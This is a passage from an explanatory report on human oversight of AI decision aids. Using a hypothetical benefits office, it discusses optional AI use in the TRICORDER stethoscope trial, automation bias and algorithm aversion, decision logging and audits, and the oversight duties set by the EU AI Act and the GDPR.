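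This estimate combines averages from different people, and participants may have tried less hard on their own because ChatGPT was available. It is also unusually hard for people to tell when they have got these puzzles wrong, because the wrong answers feel right. An experienced caseworker may have a better sense of which claims he is likely to get wrong.

In Shaw and Nave's study, participants who trusted AI more consulted ChatGPT more often and were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people handed more decisions to the AI when they were more confident it would be right. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

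### TRICORDER: a tool that doctors could leave in the drawer

TRICORDER, a large British trial, tested what happens when professionals can choose whether to use an AI at work. The tool was a stethoscope that makes a 15-second recording of heart sounds and the heart's electrical activity (an electrocardiogram). Three algorithms then give yes-or-no predictions for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), and valve disease.

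In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive the stethoscopes and 109 to carry on as usual. The trial's protocol, published under the same main title (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), left the use of the device to each clinician's discretion and set no rules about which patients to examine. Clinicians in the stethoscope group received one in-person training session, a summary sheet next to the device and a local guideline on how to act on its predictions.

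The practices recorded 12,725 examinations by 972 users, an average of 13 per user. Even if every examination was of a different patient, users examined less than 2% of the 701,933 people registered with those practices with the device.

After 12 months, practices with the device were diagnosing new cases of heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other practices (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The top of that interval is an increase of only 2%, as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The researchers also found no difference in whether patients received the diagnosis in the community or after a hospital admission, although earlier detection in the community was one of the trial's main aims.

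Use of the device was uneven and declined over time. Pillay writes in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, a commentary on the trial, that nearly 40% of the practices had stopped using it by the twelfth month and that five practices made 34% of the recordings. That would leave the other 91 with an average of fewer than eight a month. The British Heart Foundation, which helped to fund the trial, reports in *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* that 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently after 12 months.

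The clinicians mostly blamed how the device fitted into their work. Pillay reports that they had to type the results into patients' records by hand and sometimes struggled to get a clean recording. When asked what would make them use it more, the clinicians ranked a link to the records system above financial incentives. In Medcalf's article for Imperial College London, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker similarly says that the device "added extra steps to routine care".

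Doctors may also have seen little benefit from using the device. Medcalf reports 1,342 new cases of heart failure in the practices that had it, about two per 1,000 registered patients. Even a perfect AI would find nothing new in most examinations, so a doctor who used it once a month could easily go a year without seeing it help anyone.

Pillay contrasts TRICORDER with EAGLE, an American trial in which an AI read electrocardiograms and automatically put an alert in the patient's record. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes that trial, which covered 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Doctors diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients when they had the AI and 1.6% when they didn't. This fits the idea that advice helps more when doctors don't have to ask for it. But the two trials tested different devices, enrolled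 different patients and counted different diagnoses, so the automatic alert is only one possible explanation for their different results.

### Patients whom doctors chose to examine

The trial also produced much more favourable figures. Patients examined with the AI stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the control practices (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.26). The ratio was 3.45 for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 for valve disease. News reports featured these comparisons in August 2025, months before the journal published the randomised result.

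Doctors chose whom to examine, so these figures do not prove that the device caused the extra diagnoses. In a hypothetical practice with 1,000 patients, 100 are short of breath. Heart failure affects 20 of the breathless patients and 9 of the others. The doctors use the AI stethoscope on 50 of the breathless patients, but it is broken, so they diagnose everyone by the usual tests. They will find heart failure in about 10 of the 50 examined patients (20%) and 19 of the other 950 (2%). Examined patients are ten times as likely to get the diagnosis, although the device had no effect.

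Kelshiker and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing examined patients with controls who had similar medical records. This removes the part of the gap that comes from recorded differences such as age, but not the part that comes from unrecorded ones, such as how breathless a patient looked in the consulting room.

Lumley adds that all the controls had a face-to-face consultation, but were not necessarily examined with any stethoscope. The researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to their records. A commenter on his post notes that the examined patients were older and had higher rates of kidney disease and high blood pressure, and doubts that statistical matching could fully correct for these differences.

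The randomised comparison avoids the problem because practices received the device at random. It measures the effect of supplying AI stethoscopes to doctors who may ignore them, which is what a health service considering optional use needs to know. It provides little evidence about what would happen if doctors used the device on every patient at risk.

Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes a smaller study that offers some evidence on that. All 357 patients were examined with both an ordinary stethoscope and an AI one, so nobody selected patients for the AI. The AI stethoscope detected 12 of the only 13 cases of audible valve disease (92.3%) and the ordinary one detected 6 (46.2%), though the AI also raised more false alarms. Trained coordinators operated the AI stethoscope instead of busy doctors, and several of the researchers were current or former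 employees of its maker. The device may well be useful to a doctor who uses it, but this study is thin evidence for that.

A benefits office could make the same mistake with its own figures. Caseworkers who ask the AI about their hardest claims may make more errors on those claims than on the rest, even if the AI is helping them. To measure the AI's effect, the office would have to remove the option to consult it on some claims, chosen at random.

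### Advice on request and advice on display

An unsure caseworker can ask the claimant for another document or pass the claim to a colleague instead of deciding. Access to an AI may make him less likely to do either.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model called Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong, so that they could distinguish deference to the AI from sensible use of a good source.

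In the first experiment, participants with AI access could choose whether to consult the AI on each question. They declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for participants without access. The AI tool failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored AI answers. This time, participants declined to answer 3% of the questions with access and 44% without it.

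Later experiments added payments for some participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth experiment, participants could request the advice, and a reminder of the payments appeared with every question. The final experiment was identical except that the advice appeared automatically.

| How the advice arrived | Money at stake? | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
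|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Letting people choose whether to see the advice protected them very little, probably because they usually chose to see it. Participants who could request advice asked for it on an average of 5.27 of the six questions when no money was at stake and 4.53 when money was at stake. They also gave more right answers when money was at stake. Participants did slightly worse when the advice appeared automatically than when they had to request it, but the automatic and on-request versions were separate experiments, so that difference is weak evidence.

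The averages imply that, under the payment rule, participants who could request AI advice lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without AI lost about 3 cents. The first group could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

Participants with AI access were also more confident in their wrong answers. In the experiment that measured confidence, with no money at stake, their average rating was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without access. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so some participants must have given up answers they would have got right without AI.

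The AI was wrong by design, and the researchers note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when it is usually right. With a good AI, answering more questions would often be an improvement. Newer models also got many of these film questions right. The benefits office is at risk in the minority of claims where the AI lacks a fact that the claimant could supply. In the case of the woman with the insurance payment, a caseworker puzzled by her $2,400 deposit could write to her and learn about the wrecked car, but if he asks the AI instead, it will label the money as wages.

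Requested advice may still differ from displayed advice in ways these experiments did not capture. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds*, Shaw advises researchers to give participants a working AI assistant that they can use or ignore, because showing them a ready-made answer tests something different. Someone who asks for help has admitted some doubt, which could make them more willing to accept the answer, but they may also have looked at the evidence first. Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure either.

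### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, showed that people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms the human alternative. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that people may want perfect predictions from an algorithm and have little tolerance for its errors.

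This could lead to many more errors in the benefits office. Suppose the caseworker who makes 700 errors with 2,000 consultations sees the AI misread an insurance payment and then asks half as often. If he is as good as before at choosing which claims to ask about, he will ask about roughly 450 of the claims he would have got wrong, instead of 900. His total rises to 1,100 errors, although the AI's accuracy hasn't changed.

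Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People who show algorithm appreciation are more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a person (*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, 2025). According to *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026), Logg and colleagues found this in tasks where people estimated numbers.

The two findings are compatible. People may start out with a preference for the algorithm and lose it once they see a mistake. Later research has suggested several other conditions that matter:

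- **The kind of task.** *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites work by Castelo and colleagues that found greater aversion in subjective tasks that seem to need human insight.
- **The stakes.** *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) compares the two original papers and infers that people avoid algorithms when a bad decision has serious consequences, such as in university admissions, and prefer them for trivial tasks such as predicting which songs will be popular. This is a guess from two papers that also differ in other ways.
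- **Expertise.** *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* reports that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field.

A caseworker classifying a deposit is doing a fairly objective task, which should make him more willing to use the AI, but he is also an expert making a serious decision, which should make him less willing. It would be hard to predict, without watching him work, how often he will consult it.

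What people say about an algorithm may also differ from how they use it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice.

Experts can also ignore good advice after seeing it. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart scans with and without an AI's assessment. Half of the scans showed a severely narrowed valve, and the AI flagged all 100 of those. The cardiologists missed 20.6% of them without the AI and 16.2% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the five consistently accepted the AI's advice.

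They had some reason for caution, since the AI also flagged 18 of the 100 scans without severe disease. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI, and the study had few readers. Still, the result shows that having an expert look at the advice may not be enough. In the benefits office, a caseworker who consulted the AI on every difficult claim but dismissed most of its advice would make nearly as many errors as one who never consulted it.

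### Should the choice be left to the caseworker?

One argument for optional use is that it lets professionals rely on their own judgment. A caseworker with an insurer's letter has information the AI may lack, and he can settle the claim without reading a recommendation based only on the bank statement. He also saves time by opening 2,000 recommendations instead of 10,000.

He also gets more practice, because he still decides 8,000 claims by himself. This should help preserve the skill he needs to spot the AI's mistakes. But if he asks the AI about every difficult claim, he will practise mostly on easy ones, and his skill at the difficult ones may fade. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weak, as the colonoscopy studies showed.

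Optional use should also reduce anchoring, because a recommendation that the caseworker never opens cannot influence him. When he does ask, he may already have formed a view from the documents, although he can also press the button before reading them. The evidence for a benefit is limited, since Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, which included an on-demand button, only partly protected people from wrong advice.

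But people may rarely use the tool. The practices in TRICORDER had trained staff and working devices, yet most used the devices rarely or stopped using them. An office that expects 700 errors because it assumes caseworkers will consult the AI on the right claims may get closer to 1,500 if they stop consulting it.

Optional use can also give similar claimants different chances of a wrong decision, depending on which caseworker handles their claims. If one caseworker chooses well when to consult the AI and a colleague with the same unaided accuracy never consults it, the first makes errors on 7% of claims and the second on 15%. Caseworkers also differ without AI, but optional access can widen the differences. If Pillay's figures are right, a patient's chance of an AI examination in TRICORDER depended heavily on where the patient was registered.

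Finally, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for not asking the AI. A caseworker who misses the lodger's rent without consulting the tool has broken no rule, and the manager who made it optional can say that it was available. Neither has clearly failed to do their job, though legal liability for ignoring advice is a separate matter. The office could require caseworkers to ask whenever they are unsure, but a caseworker who was certain that the money was a loan could still decide without asking and not break that rule.

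## Automatic logging: what is recorded and what the record can show

To know whether caseworkers ask the AI about the right claims, a manager needs a record of what they did. Automatic logging provides one, but what the office can learn from it depends on which details the system kept.

### One log entry, field by field

Suppose the office lets caseworkers choose whether to open the recommendation, but asks them to enter a first judgement before they do. The caseworker who handles the woman's insurance payment enters "grant", opens the recommendation to refuse, and changes his mind. A full log entry might look like this:

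| Field | Entry | What the office could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Claim 4417, food assistance | Whom to contact if the decision was wrong |
| Model version | 3.2, in use since 2 March | Whether an update caused a run of similar mistakes |
| Input | Copies of the form and bank statement, as the AI received them at 09:02 | Whether the AI misread good data or received bad data |
| Recommendation | Refuse: wages above the limit | Whether the AI was wrong |
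| Displayed | Yes, at 10:10 | Whether the AI could have influenced the decision |
| First judgement | Grant, at 10:09 | What the caseworker would have decided alone |
| Final decision | Refuse, at 10:12 | Whether he followed the AI |
| Reason | "Wages take her over the limit" | How he understood the evidence |
| Time spent | 7 minutes, with the bank statement open for 40 seconds | Whether he had time to check |
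| Later outcome | Appeal panel reversed the refusal on 9 April | Whether the decision was right |

Without the first judgement and the display time, the log shows only that the AI recommended refusal, the caseworker refused and the appeal panel disagreed. The AI's recommendation may have led him to change a correct judgement, or he may never have opened it and mistaken the deposit for wages by himself. In the first case the office has a problem with how people use the AI, and in the second it has a caseworker who needs to learn about one-off payments and might have done well to ask for a second opinion.

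The same ambiguity affects totals. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge would have agreed with the formula most of the time even without seeing its recommendation. Researchers could work this out only because the records separated hearings with the recommendation from hearings without it.

Even a logged display time shows only that the caseworker could have seen the recommendation. It may have been at the bottom of a page he never scrolled down.

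The input field has to hold a copy of the data rather than a link to the live file, because the file may change later. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not have measured the effects of the software fault at the Allegheny County hotline if the county had overwritten the faulty scores.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) base their approach to records on English administrative law, in which courts generally ask whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the best outcome. They want organisations to keep records from the purchase of a system through to its audit, because many problems start outside the model. For each decision, they recommend recording the model's inputs and outputs, what the user saw, and details such as times and versions. They stress that these records must capture "what actually occurs", because daily practice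 tends to drift from written procedure. The office's manual may tell caseworkers to read the bank statement before opening the recommendation, but the manager needs the recorded times to find out whether they do.

Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything, because an investigator may then be unable to find the useful records. They suggest choosing what to record based on who is likely to need an account of the decision and what that person could understand.

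Standards bodies are working on a common format for logs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of international standard 24970, sets out requirements for logging events in AI systems and a shared way of describing them. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported on 5 June that this standard had just reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. Both drafts are meant to help with the logging duty in the EU's AI Act. The European version of 24970 is listed for publication in June 2027. According to VDE, a German technology association, the companion draft covers how to use risk management to identify which events to log, so an office that follows it will still have to make some of those choices itself.

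### Shadow mode in the running example

In shadow mode, the caseworkers make the same 1,500 errors on the 10,000 claims as they would without the AI, because logging alone does not change their decisions.

If the AI's errors are independent of the caseworkers' errors, the log will contain the same 1,850 disagreements as when a caseworker judged every claim first. The caseworkers are wrong in 1,425 of them and the AI in 425. The log records the 75 claims that both get wrong as agreements, with nothing to distinguish them from the 8,075 that both get right.

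The office could ask an expert to settle the 1,850 disputed claims. At six minutes each, this would take 185 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to review all the claims. An expert who was always right would find 1,425 of the caseworkers' 1,500 errors. The letters would already have gone out, but the office could still pay the people it had wrongly refused.

This exercise would also show whether the AI or the caseworkers were more accurate, and by how much. Let *P* be the number of errors the caseworkers make, *A* the number the AI makes and *S* the number they share. The expert finds *P* − *S* errors by the caseworkers and *A* − *S* by the AI. Subtracting one from the other gives

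(*P* − *S*) − (*A* − *S*) = *P* − *A* = 1,425 − 425 = 1,000

The shared errors cancel, so the office learns that the AI would make exactly 1,000 fewer errors, but not how many errors either of them makes in total, because the office still doesn't know *S*.

The number of disagreements, *P* + *A* − 2*S*, can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose some bank statements are so badly scanned that both the AI and the caseworkers misread them, and the shared errors rise from 75 to 300 while each side's total stays the same. The number of disagreements falls to 1,400. A manager might take this as good news, but the expert would now have no reason to look at 300 of the wrong decisions.

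Shadow mode also can't show how well caseworkers will use the advice once they see it. The office would know how well the AI and the caseworkers perform separately, but it can measure the catch rate and the false-override rate only when people respond to recommendations.

Professional tennis went through something close to a shadow-mode period. Hawk-Eye is a camera system that reconstructs where a ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres according to its maker. It recorded balls at some tournaments before players could use it to challenge a call. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 men's matches from before challenges were introduced in 2006 with 589 from after. The earlier period was not a pure shadow mode, because television commentators could already show Hawk-Eye replays that embarrassed an official. But officials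 made their calls without seeing the system's result, and the researchers could identify wrong calls that no player challenged.

### What an office can calculate

The office can use a log of recommendations, decisions and times to calculate override rates for each caseworker, type of claim and group of claimants. It can also track these rates from month to month and measure how long decisions take. None of this requires knowing the correct answer to any claim, so the figures cannot show whether the decisions are good.

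Small differences in override rates between caseworkers usually mean little. Someone who reviews 1,000 claims a month and overrides 3% of recommendations will make about 30 overrides a month on average, but chance alone could easily produce 20 or 40. Differences between groups of claimants are hard to interpret even when they are large. If caseworkers override 8% of recommended refusals for families and 4% for single people, the AI may be making more mistakes about families, or the caseworkers may be more reluctant to turn families away.

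A log is better at showing that something has changed. The caseworkers and the AI disagree on 18.5% of claims in shadow mode. If the AI's accuracy dropped from 95% to 90%, and errors stayed independent, they would disagree on 22%. With 10,000 claims a month, a jump of 3.5 percentage points is far too big to be chance. But the rate would rise by the same amount if the caseworkers' accuracy fell from 85% to about 81% instead. To tell which had changed, the manager would need other clues, such as a new model version on the day the rate jumped.

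Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Union data-protection supervisor's briefing on human oversight says this raises the question of whether the officers were using their own judgment. As with the override rate in Catalan prisons, the figure alone is not enough to tell.

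Logged times are better evidence that a check was skipped than that it was done. If a caseworker decides a claim three seconds after opening it, he has not read the bank statement. If he takes six minutes, he may have read it carefully or been on the phone about another claim.

### Outcomes that never arrive

The last field in the log entry, the later outcome, would show which decisions were right, but for many claims it stays empty. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision itself determines whether anyone learns the outcome, as with the arrestees in Dane County who had to post cash bail. Almog and colleagues avoided the problem in tennis because Hawk-Eye records where the ball landed regardless of the official's call.

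In the benefits office, a later check may expose a wrongful payment, but a wrongful refusal is usually discovered only if the claimant appeals. Suppose caseworkers accept all 1,000 of the AI's recommendations to refuse, and 200 are wrong. Suppose also that 5% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, the rate Cigna expected for its PXDX denials, and that they all win. The log will then contain 10 known mistakes, which suggests an error rate of 1% when the actual rate is 20%.

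Selective labels also distort comparisons between caseworkers. A strict caseworker mostly makes mistakes by refusing people, and few of those mistakes are discovered, while a more generous colleague mostly makes mistakes by paying people, which a payment audit can find. If the office ranks them by known errors, the strict caseworker may look better even if he makes more mistakes. Logging more claims would not fix this, because the same kinds of outcome would still be missing.

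### Auditing a random sample

The office can fill in missing outcomes by picking claims at random and working out the right answer itself. It has most to learn from claims where the caseworker accepted the recommendation, because nobody else has a reason to reopen them.

Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen accepted claims and find no errors. If the true error rate among accepted claims were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked approximates this limit when no errors are found, so 1,000 claims without an error would give a limit of about 0.3%.

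With a limit of 1%, there could still be nearly 100 wrong decisions among 10,000 claims. That limit holds only if the auditors never miss an error. If they catch only 40% of errors, like the careful caseworker, a sample of 300 with no errors found gives a limit of about 2.5%. Auditors should therefore decide each claim without seeing the AI's or the caseworker's answer, which may lead them to make the same mistake.

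The auditors can also estimate the error rate from a sample that contains errors. The careful caseworker accepts 9,705 of the AI's recommendations, and 300 of those (3.1%) are wrong. A sample of 300 accepted recommendations would typically contain about nine errors. From nine errors, the auditors could estimate that roughly 1.5% to 5.6% of all accepted recommendations are wrong, or about 150 to 540 claims.

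If they also checked all 295 of his overrides, they would find that 200 were right. Combined with the estimated number of wrong recommendations he accepted, this would put his catch rate between about 27% and 58%. The whole audit would take about 60 hours.

Random samples are poor at finding problems that affect few people. If one group makes up a tenth of claimants, about 30 of the 300 audited claims will be theirs, and finding no errors in those 30 only shows that the group's error rate is below about 10%. The European Union briefing recommends samples that represent different groups, with heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system is unsure. Auditors who sample some cases more heavily must weight the results before estimating an overall error rate. The briefing also notes that sampling comes too late for people already harmed by a wrong decision and doesn't help those whose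 cases aren't selected.

### Planting test cases

An office can measure the catch rate more directly by planting claims with recommendations it knows to be wrong. Airports do something similar with threat image projection. This technology inserts pictures of weapons and other threats into the X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether he spotted the threat.

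The benefits office could invent 100 claimants, prepare their documents, attach a wrong recommendation to each claim and mix the claims in with real ones. If caseworkers corrected 40 of the 100, their catch rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. This estimate is more precise than the audit's and would take about 10 hours of caseworkers' time, plus the work of inventing the claims. The estimate for a single caseworker would be much rougher, since someone who caught four out of ten of these claims could have a true catch rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

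Immediate feedback would also help to stop a caseworker from trusting the AI more with every error he misses. If the office told him that he had just refused an invented claimant on the AI's bad advice, he would have a reason to look more closely at the next claim.

An invented insurance payment in a planted claim may be easier to spot than the AI's real mistakes, so the office should copy past errors where it can. Planting also makes errors more common. A caseworker whose AI is right 99% of the time sees about ten wrong recommendations in 1,000 claims, and ten planted ones would double that. He may become more alert, which is good for claimants, but his measured catch rate would then be higher than his rate without the tests. The test also covers only wrong recommendations, so a caseworker who overrode everything would score 100%. The office would still need to check his ordinary overrides.

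### Does being recorded change how people decide?

People may check an AI more carefully if they expect to be held accountable for the result. The classic experiments on this used a simulated flight task. In a version Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students tracked a target, followed their position on a map and watched four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that reported events and told them what to do. The aid failed to report six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

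Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). They still responded correctly to more events over the whole session, about 89 of 100 compared with 84 for the unaided group, because the aid was usually right.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether accountability reduced these errors. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable.

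It is less clear that accountability works on professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots airline-style cockpit automation and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did better, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel that way. Most pilots presumably already feel a strong sense of responsibility, which the experiment could do little to increase.

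Other experiments also had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable. Kupfer and Prassl (2023), in *Check the box!*, studied people choosing between job applicants with an AI's help. Telling them that the system could make errors made them check more, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not.

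Accountability can also make people use good advice less. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 American freelancers sorted images into categories, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answers. They knew that an HR evaluator would help decide who got a better-paid second job. The evaluator saw only final accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

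Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when this was private and in 26.2% when the evaluator could see it, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They had nothing obvious to gain from resisting the AI, since they knew the evaluator had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. Almog found that they worried about seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. This worry may have been justified, because when some of the workers later rated one another, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

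A caseworker could also react the opposite way and agree with the AI to protect himself. If he overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong, the log shows that he ignored good advice, but if he accepts a wrong recommendation, he can point to the AI. Suppose he expects *b* times as much blame for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance, and thinks a recommendation has probability *p* of being wrong. He risks blame of (1 − *p*) × *b* by overriding and *p* by accepting, so if he cares only about blame, he overrides when

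*p* > *b* / (1 + *b*)

If *b* is 3, he accepts recommendations he thinks are 70% likely to be wrong. If *b* is 0.5, as it might be when colleagues look down on people who rely on the AI, he overrides recommendations he thinks are probably right. The freelancers behaved as if *b* were below 1.

There is little evidence for defensive agreement. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Albright, which found that lenient bail recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. This fits the idea that a recommendation gives judges "reputational cover" if someone they release is later arrested. But that motive is inferred from their decisions, and judges might follow a recommendation for other reasons. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla similarly argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who must answer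 to someone else may choose the advice they expect that person to value.

Scrutiny can change which mistakes people make without changing how many. After tennis players gained the right to challenge calls, officials became more likely to call a close ball "in". The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 millimetres inside it. The error rate for all balls within 100 millimetres of the line fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance.

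Almog and colleagues think officials were trying to avoid having an "out" call reversed, which is more awkward than having an "in" call reversed. An "out" call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was in, the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may argue. The tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, but officials also shifted their calls within a match after a public reversal, which makes the explanation more convincing.

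A benefits office could create the same incentive by auditing only its payments. Caseworkers would learn that they are held to account for wrongful payments but rarely for wrongful refusals, and they might start refusing doubtful claims. Auditing refusals as well would remove much of that incentive.

In all of these studies, people expected someone to judge or correct them, so a log that nobody reads may have no effect on how people decide.

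### Empty clicks, watched staff and private documents

A click on "accept" doesn't prove that anyone made a judgment, and neither does a typed reason, which a caseworker can paste into every claim. A record of which documents he opened is better evidence, but if he learns that his manager looks at it, he can leave the bank statement open while he answers his email. Reviews of planted claims are harder to fake because he has to find the error to pass. A log on its own is most useful for showing that a check could not have happened, for example because he never opened the file.

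A log of every click also records in detail how someone spends the working day. A benefits office could easily turn it into monthly scorecards like Cigna's. This would be unpleasant for staff and could also make their decisions worse, by rewarding speed or by discouraging them from taking good advice, as happened with the freelancers Almog studied.

The office could limit managers to team totals and let only auditors see individual records. But a team total can hide one caseworker who accepts everything. A reasonable compromise might be to open an individual's records only after planted claims or an audit suggest a problem, and to tell staff about this rule in advance.

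Claimants have privacy interests too. The full entry for claim 4417 contains a copy of the woman's bank statement, and 10,000 such entries would tempt a thief. Cobbe and colleagues add that police or surveillance agencies may take an interest in such records, and that the risks are greatest for people who are already vulnerable. They recommend encryption, limits on access and a log of who has viewed the records.

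Deleting the documents early would protect the woman's privacy, but without the bank statement, nobody could show that the AI had misclassified an insurance payment as wages. The office could keep the full entry until the time for appeals and audits has passed, then delete the documents and keep only the recommendation, the decision and the times. It could still calculate override rates from these. But if someone discovered a fault in the AI two years later, the office could list the people it might have wronged but couldn't check whether it had, because the documents would be gone.

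## What the law requires of the person and of the record

The law affects how long the office must keep the entry for claim 4417 and whether the caseworker had to look at the AI's recommendation. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use certain AI systems to have people who can oversee them. The main rule on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, applies only when no person took a real part in the decision. An organisation can therefore avoid the duties under that rule by adding a reviewer, so courts and regulators have to decide how much the reviewer must do.

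The table sorts these two laws and some British and American rules by what they demand.

| Rule | Must a person review each recommendation? | What record does it call for? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | No, but people must be able to disregard or override the system | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Usually, and it takes two people | The same, plus who confirmed the match |
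| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the organisation wants to stay outside the rule | Enough to show that the person's part was real |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | As under the GDPR, but the rule restricts fewer decisions | As under the GDPR |
| California's privacy regulations | Only if the business wants to stay outside the rules | Enough to explain a decision on request |
| California's health-insurance law | Yes, before a refusal on medical grounds | Regulators must be able to inspect the tool |
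| US rules on medical decision software | No, but the clinician must be able to check the basis | No log of decisions |

### The AI Act gives people the power to disagree

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits. It divides these duties between the provider and the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions of both. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under the provider's own name. The deployer uses the system, so the benefits office is a deployer.

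The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the main rule on human oversight, which is that providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

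Article 14 does not oblige anyone to examine every recommendation. The caseworker could grant the woman's claim without opening the AI's advice, because the article protects his power not to use the system. It also does not specify who holds these powers. An office could give them to each caseworker, or to a supervisor who monitors results across thousands of claims and seldom reviews an individual one.

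The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, so case-by-case review can still become compulsory. If the instructions tell caseworkers to check every recommended refusal, the office has to arrange it. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Arguably, a caseworker with 36 seconds per claim lacks support, and one who needs permission to disagree lacks authority. But the article sets no minimum time and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

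Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. A warning on the screen might be enough to satisfy that wording, but awareness is a weak remedy. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong and still followed many of the false ones. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can't control how many claims an office gives each caseworker.

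The clearest requirement for individual review concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. When police use such a system on recorded material, they may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on its output.

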